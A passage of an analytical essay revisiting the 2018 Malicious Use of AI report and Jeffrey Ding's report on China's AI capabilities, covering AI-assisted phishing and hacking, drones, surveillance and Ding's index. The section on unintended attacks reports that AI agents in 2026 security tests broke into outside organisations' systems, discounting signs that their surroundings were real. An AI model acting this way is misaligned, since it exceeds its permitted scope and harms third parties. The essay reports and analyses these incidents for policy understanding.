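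The analysis doesn't settle Castro's objection, because Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out the benefits of publication to science and the economy. Those benefits can make a paper worth publishing even if it helps attackers more than defenders. Their argument is also weaker for AI that finds flaws in software, since those flaws can often be patched.

### Digital attacks since 2018

The report's five-year horizon ended in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then its forecast of voice impersonation had come true. Its central forecast, mass-scale spear phishing, was much harder to confirm because such attacks are hard to recognise.

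*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) later provided better evidence, from a test of phishing emails on 101 participants in four groups. Arbitrary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click on a link. Emails by human experts got 54%, as did emails from an AI system that researched each person and wrote the message without help. When a person also checked and improved the system's work, 56% clicked. With about 25 people in each group, the last three results are indistinguishable, but all are far higher than the first. Unlike the 2016 Twitter test, the experiment had a comparison group, though it too measured only clicks. The team estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences, which is close to what the Malicious Use report had argued from first principles.

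Attackers have also started using AI to automate real hacking. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. But Claude made things up, including login details that didn't work, which slowed the attackers down.

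Anthropic could describe the operation because Claude runs on a central service, where the company can see how people use it. This visibility is a point in favour of central access. It also skews the public record towards misuse of centrally hosted models, since nobody keeps usage logs when attackers download a model and run it themselves.

Defenders have gained too. In the phishing experiment, a language model recognised well over 90% of the suspicious emails, including some that had looked harmless to people. In 2025 DARPA, which had run the contest that Mayhem won, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and patched 43 of them. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an assessment by more than a hundred experts, left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

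### Drones

By early 2023 drones had disrupted airports and damaged oil facilities, but these attacks did not depend on the kind of autonomy that the Malicious Use report described. The nearest case was in Libya, where forces had used drones able to attack without a data link to an operator, according to a 2021 report by a United Nations panel. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed anyone by itself.

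Autonomy has since become common in the war in Ukraine, where both sides use drones that can keep following a target after jamming cuts off the pilot. Armies wanted autonomy largely because jamming was a successful defence. The Malicious Use report also discussed drones that catch other drones, with the concern that they might cost too much. Ukraine now uses cheap interceptors in large numbers.

The technology now exists, but mostly states have it. The Malicious Use report had warned especially about small groups and individuals, and an attack by one person using a swarm of drones that recognise faces remains hypothetical.

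### Surveillance and influence campaigns

Some of the surveillance that the Malicious Use report forecast already existed. In one scenario, police question a man because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. Within days of the report's publication, Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities in Xinjiang, in western China, were using a system that combined data on residents and picked out people for investigation, some of whom they detained.

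Fake video had less political effect by 2023 than the Malicious Use report had warned it might. The best-known example, a clip from March 2022 in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender, was crude and fooled few people for long. Text was more useful to propagandists. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including influence campaigns, scams and hacking groups, and that they mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods. That fits the report's prediction that existing threats would expand. The effect of such campaigns on people's opinions is still about as unclear as it was in 2018.

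### Attacks that nobody intended

In 2026, several leading developers disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had entered outside organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests, though the testers had not meant them to attack those organisations. In some cases the testers had told the agents that everything was a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

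These cases fall between the deliberate harm that the Malicious Use report covered and the accidents it set aside. To the affected organisation they look like a malicious attack, and better security would help against both. But the report also relied on deterring and punishing attackers, which doesn't work when there is no attacker to deter. The report did consider future, very capable systems that somebody might give dangerous goals, but in these tests the assigned goals were legitimate and the harm came from how the agents pursued them.

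The tests were the kind of work the Malicious Use report had recommended, which included red teaming and research to predict what AI would let hackers do. An agent that can break into a practice target can also break into a real one, so the people testing it have to contain it.

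## What did the China report find, and how sound was its measure?

In the China report, Jeffrey Ding found that the Chinese government seriously intended to lead the world in AI, but that China had only about half of the United States' AI capabilities. He also found that many Western accounts misunderstood how China's strategy worked. He had better evidence for his description of the strategy than for his estimate of China's AI capabilities.

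Ding was new to the subject when he wrote the report for the Governance of AI Program, but he spoke fluent Mandarin and had worked at the US State Department and Hong Kong's Legislative Council. He used his own translations of Chinese policy documents and books, statistics that others had collected, and conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. Few English-speaking analysts had read the Chinese texts. In an article that The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) summarised, Ding explained that most Chinese researchers can read English and soon see major Western work in translation, but that the reverse is not true. He tried to correct this with a weekly newsletter of translations, *ChinAI Newsletter*, which reached its 361st issue in mid-2026.

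### The State Council's plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. Two professors who had advised on it said that officials had experienced a "Sputnik moment" the year before, when the AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The plan had three stages:

| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | AI-related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | RMB 150 billion ($22.5 billion) | RMB 1 trillion ($150.8 billion) |
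| 2025 | World-leading in some fields | RMB 400 billion ($60.3 billion) | RMB 5 trillion ($754 billion) |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | RMB 1 trillion ($150.8 billion) | RMB 10 trillion ($1.5 trillion) |

The sums are minimum targets for gross output, which counts an industry's sales to other industries as well as to final customers. A market research firm expected the core industry to produce about RMB 15 billion in 2017, so the first target meant tenfold growth in three years. Ding warned that the government might have started from a different estimate. He also found the distinction between the two columns unclear. Roughly, core AI is general-purpose technology such as chips and computer vision, and related industries build it into cars, robots and other products. An official who wanted to report success could reclassify companies from one column to the other, so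 the targets are more useful as evidence of ambition than as a measure of progress.

### Four beliefs about China's AI

China's AI planning began before the 2017 plan, which many people treated as its start. A State Council plan from 2016 had already ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks, and in February 2017 the government had added AI to its list of "megaprojects", a kind of well-funded national research programme that dates from 2006. The city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the 2017 plan came out. Companies had moved even earlier, and New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) also pointed out that China's technology giants had invested heavily well before the government set targets. This is the most secure of Ding's four corrections because the dates are enough to establish it.

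Ding also disputed that China's effort was top-down and monolithic. His best evidence was a quarrel between ministries. An earlier plan had shared responsibility for AI among four agencies, but the 2017 plan assigned implementation to one of them, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and did not mention the other three. The industry ministry published its own three-year plan that December. Private companies also had plans, and Alibaba alone announced $15 billion of research spending.

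This evidence counts more against "monolithic" than against "top-down". The government had chosen four companies to lead national AI projects in fields such as self-driving cars, and had put more than $1 billion into startups through state investment funds. More than 35 technology companies had set up Communist Party committees. Ding later thought he had paid too much attention to the centre. In an August 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), he said that if he rewrote the report he would look more at local governments and lesser-known firms such as iFlytek, a speech recognition company.

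Ding answered the belief that China was winning an AI arms race with his index and the suggestion that China might define winning differently. By 2019 he rejected the arms race comparison altogether. He said Britain and France could count each other's ironclad warships in the nineteenth century, but AI has no comparable unit to count. He thought countries were competing over who could best absorb advances from abroad and spread them through the economy. At least one Chinese writer has since taken a similar view. The writer's essay, summarised in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, advises China to maintain approximate parity with the United States and not try to crush it.

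The last belief was that hardly anyone in China discussed AI safety and ethics. Ding had translated parts of a 2017 book by researchers at the technology company Tencent and a government institute, who called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. He also described a seminar that November. A law school dean there urged people not to worry too much about AI, while another lawyer wanted scholars to deal with its risks in advance. In its plan, the State Council promised initial laws and ethical norms by 2025.

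Ding also reported figures that suggest there was little discussion of AI safety in China. Only one of more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI worked at a Chinese institution, as did only three of the 3,462 researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. These figures measure contact with Western groups, though, and Chinese researchers could discuss safety without it. One book and one seminar disprove the claim that there was no discussion, but they don't show that discussion affected what companies built. Ding made a similar point in 2019, when he said that statements of principle are ineffective unless somebody enforces them.

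China now enforces some rules. Since July 2026, platforms that host human-like chatbots with more than 100,000 monthly users have had to submit a security assessment to the internet regulator, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. Such rules may serve political control as much as safety, and they may not last. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle since 2017 in which the leadership shifts its priorities between control and growth, depending on how strong it thinks China's technology and economy are.

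### How the AI Potential Index works

Ding divided AI development into four drivers: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. For each driver, he averaged measures of a country's percentage share of the world total. He then averaged the four results.

| Driver | Measures | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production (2015); funding for makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip (2017) | (4 + 7.6) / 2 = 5.8 | (50 + 42.4) / 2 = 46.2 |
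| Data | Mobile phone users (2016) | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference (2015) | (13.1 + 20.5) / 2 = 16.8 | (26.2 + 48.4) / 2 = 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies (2017); investment (2012–2016); startup funding (2017) | (23 + 6.6 + 48) / 3 = 25.9 | (42 + 43.4 + 38) / 3 = 41.1 |
| **Index** | Average of the four drivers | **17** | **33** |

China led only in data. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, argued that data would matter more than anything else, and the index offers a way to test this. Let data have the weight *w* and each of the other drivers a weight of 1. The countries draw level when

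48.5 + 20*w* = 124.6 + 5.5*w*

which gives *w* = 76.1 / 14.5, or about 5.25. Ding's own answer was "over four times". He multiplied the data score by a factor and divided the other scores by the same factor, which came to about 2.29. The relative weight is that number squared, or 5.25 again, so his wording was correct but somewhat loose. Lu would have to believe that data matters more than five times as much as chips, and more than five times as much as research.

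### Testing the index

Ding called the index a first cut and said that the relative sizes of the scores mattered more than the exact numbers. The relative sizes also change with the method:

| Version | China | United States | China as a share of the US score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's index | 17.1 | 32.5 | 53% |
| Consistent count of phone users | 16.7 | 32.5 | 51% |
| Other estimate of investment | 19.3 | 33.2 | 58% |
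| Without the data driver | 16.2 | 41.5 | 39% |
| Geometric mean of the drivers | 15.0 | 25.0 | 60% |

The second row fixes a small inconsistency. If 416.7 million American phone users are 5.5% of the world total, China's 1.4 billion are about 18.5%, not 20%. The third row uses an investment estimate that Ding quoted in his text but left out of the index. That estimate gave China 33% of the world's AI funding instead of 6.6%. The last row multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so high scores in some drivers can't easily make up for a very low score in another. That seems more realistic, since a country needs chips to train a model, however much data it has.

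The United States stays well ahead in all five versions, and China's score is between about two fifths and three fifths of the American score. But these tests change only how the score is calculated from the measures, so if the measures are poor, all five versions are wrong.

The measure of data is the weakest. Ding wanted each country's share of the world's data but could not find a figure for the United States, so he counted phone users instead. In 2019 he called this "very raw" and pointed out that phones have no bearing on who will lead in autonomous vehicles. Counting phone users also does not measure the quality or variety of the data. Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018) made a related objection, that China's data all came from China and was therefore narrow.

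The hardware score leaves out graphics processors (GPUs), which Ding described as the best chips for training AI. Half of the score depends on the funding of four FPGA companies, two in each country. Four of the ten leading American chip companies specialised in GPUs and none of the Chinese ones did, so the index probably made China's hardware look better than it was.

The measure also mixes years, since the conference figures stop at 2015 while one of the funding figures is from 2017. This matters because China's share of global funding for AI startups rose from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. With the 2016 figure, China's index would have been 14.

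Ding gave the four drivers equal weight because experts disagreed about which mattered most. Equal weighting is a defensible starting point, but critics of such rankings often object to it. Chatham House (2023) complained that a well-known index of governments' readiness for AI gave equal weight to whether a country had a national AI strategy and to its rate of internet use. Stanford HAI (2024), which also publishes a country index, acknowledged that weighting and aggregation attract substantial criticism. Neither was writing about Ding, but the objection applies to his measure too.

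### Growth, weapons and social control

Ding thought China's interest in AI was mainly economic. Its population was ageing, and it needed higher productivity to meet its growth targets. He cited forecasts that AI could add 26% to China's GDP and that machines could take over 51% of its work activities, more than in any other country. He also warned of speculative over-investment and a wider gap between skilled and unskilled workers.

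Ding was more cautious about military use. Chinese academic writing on it was mostly abstract, and much of it was about American research. The armed forces had not agreed on what AI would mean for war, though Ding expected them to adopt more unmanned vehicles and noted that secret projects would not show up in public sources. A less reassuring report from the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2019), found that Chinese leaders worried about an arms race but that most of them considered greater military use of AI inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively. This finding is no less worrying if one rejects the arms race comparison, as Ding did.

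On social governance, Ding shared some of the concerns about authoritarian surveillance raised in the Malicious Use report. The State Council expected AI to play an "irreplaceable" role in maintaining social stability, and the police were reportedly building the world's largest face recognition database. Ding described plans for a "social credit system" that would rate every citizen's trustworthiness and affect their chances of getting a mortgage or a job. But he noted that only local pilots were running, and that a new national privacy standard might limit such schemes. By 2019 he was warning that Westerners projected their worst fears about technology onto China and overlooked surveillance at home.

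### Reception

The index measures shares of the world's chips, researchers and companies, among other things, not the quality of AI systems, so Axios misread it when it reported in April 2018 that Chinese AI was "half as good" as American AI. Ding told Axios that some of the rhetoric about China's advances was overblown. Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, presented him as a counterpoint to the conventional wisdom that China would soon lead in AI. Shephard Media, in *Deciphering China's AI militarisation*, concluded from his report that China faced as many hurdles as the United States in using AI militarily.

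Other researchers were more impressed by China's progress. The Jakarta Post (2019) reported a study from the Allen Institute, an American AI research organisation, that found China was overtaking the United States in high-impact papers. ITIF's *China Is Rapidly Catching the Us in Battle for AI Supremacy* (2019) highlighted a comparison by the Center for Data Innovation that showed China quickly narrowing the gap. These findings don't contradict Ding's, because they describe how the gap was changing, while he estimated its size at one moment. He could not measure the change because he had not calculated his index for earlier years.

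When Ding testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, in 2019, he had dropped the single score. According to a summary of his testimony by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), he compared scientific inputs and outputs, layers of the industry from basic software to applications, and separate fields such as computer vision. He concluded that China was "not poised to overtake" the United States. These separate comparisons could show a mixed picture. China had filed about 900 patents on face recognition in 2017 and the United States fewer than 150, while American companies were well ahead in self-driving cars.

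The commission was more alarmed in its annual report that November. It warned that Chinese advances could undermine American economic leadership and give China an advantage in warfare (quoted in TechNode, 2019). But it agreed with Ding that China was behind in chips and talent.

### From invention to diffusion

Ding later moved away from the question of who invents the most. The National Committee on United States-China Relations (NCUSCR) says his research looks at how earlier technological revolutions influenced the rise and fall of great powers. His *China's AI Implementation Gap* argues that for a technology with as many uses as AI, a country's ability to spread it through the economy deserves more attention than its ability to produce breakthroughs. He thinks China is weak at spreading technology, citing its limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and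 a shortage of skills.

This is also a criticism of his own index, which counts chips, experts and companies but not the factories and hospitals that use AI. A country could therefore score well on the index but benefit little from AI.

### How the comparison looks in 2026

Ding's 2018 judgment that catching up in hardware might "take a long time, if it happens at all" was a good one. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, cites an estimate that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power in April 2025 and China 15%. The Taiwanese company TSMC can make more than eleven times as many of the most advanced chips as Huawei and its Chinese partner SMIC. But American export controls are a large part of the reason, so the gap doesn't show what China could have done with free access to foreign equipment.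 Regulators closed further loopholes in the controls in April 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*. In older types of chip, which cars and robots need in large numbers, China's share of world production rose from about 17% in 2015 to 40% in 2025.

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Goujon and colleagues found that every model to advance the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models followed three to fourteen months later. In 2025 American developers released 45 notable models and Chinese developers 31. Ding had written that Chinese researchers quickly reproduced the best algorithms but produced less fundamental innovation. His first claim has held up well, but the second needs qualifying because Chinese laboratories have since developed new ways to train good models with less computing power.

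Part of Chinese developers' success may come from distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Goujon and colleagues say the gap in models has narrowed while the gap in computing power has grown, partly because of distillation of American models, better algorithms, evasion of export controls and loopholes in the rules. In August 2026 the US government was considering penalties for industrial-scale distillation, which Chinese developers allegedly practise, and tighter limits on their access to American computing power. Such measures would test how much they depend on American technology. Distillation also shows a limit of national indexes such as Ding's, which assigns each capability to one country and so cannot account for a Chinese model trained on an American model's outputs.

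Ding counted 39,200 AI experts in China and 78,700 in the United States, and thought China's shortage of experts helped explain its weakness in basic research. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the talent gap resulted from the shortage of computing power. Researchers prefer laboratories where they can run many experiments, and those who can run only a few learn less.

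Investment has changed the most. China's startups raised more than America's in 2017, but American companies spent ten times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2025. These are different kinds of spending, but both show that investment can shift quickly and that a single year's figure is of little use.

Goujon and colleagues also built an index, which scores eight layers of technology from 0 to 4, mainly by market share. It gives China 2.7 for AI models and the United States 2.5, even though American models perform better, because it also counts adoption. A simple average of all eight layers, which Goujon and colleagues do not calculate, would put China ahead by 1.7 to 1.3, largely because of raw materials, energy and devices. An average of only chips, cloud computing, models and applications would give China 54% of the American score. This is almost the same as Ding's ratio in 2018,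 which is a coincidence, but the two averages show how much the result depends on which layers are included. Ding's list left out energy, and China may have enough electricity by 2030 to match American computing power even with less efficient chips.

China's current policy tests Ding's later argument about diffusion. Kong and Li (2026), in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, report that the recommendations for the next five-year plan adopt an "AI+" initiative to bring AI into every sector. The government wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027. Goujon and colleagues think cheap models and a huge manufacturing sector give China an advantage in spreading AI, while Ding has stressed the obstacles. The target may not settle the matter, because it is unclear what counts as penetration. Surveys of how many Chinese firms use AI, and for what, would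 be better evidence.
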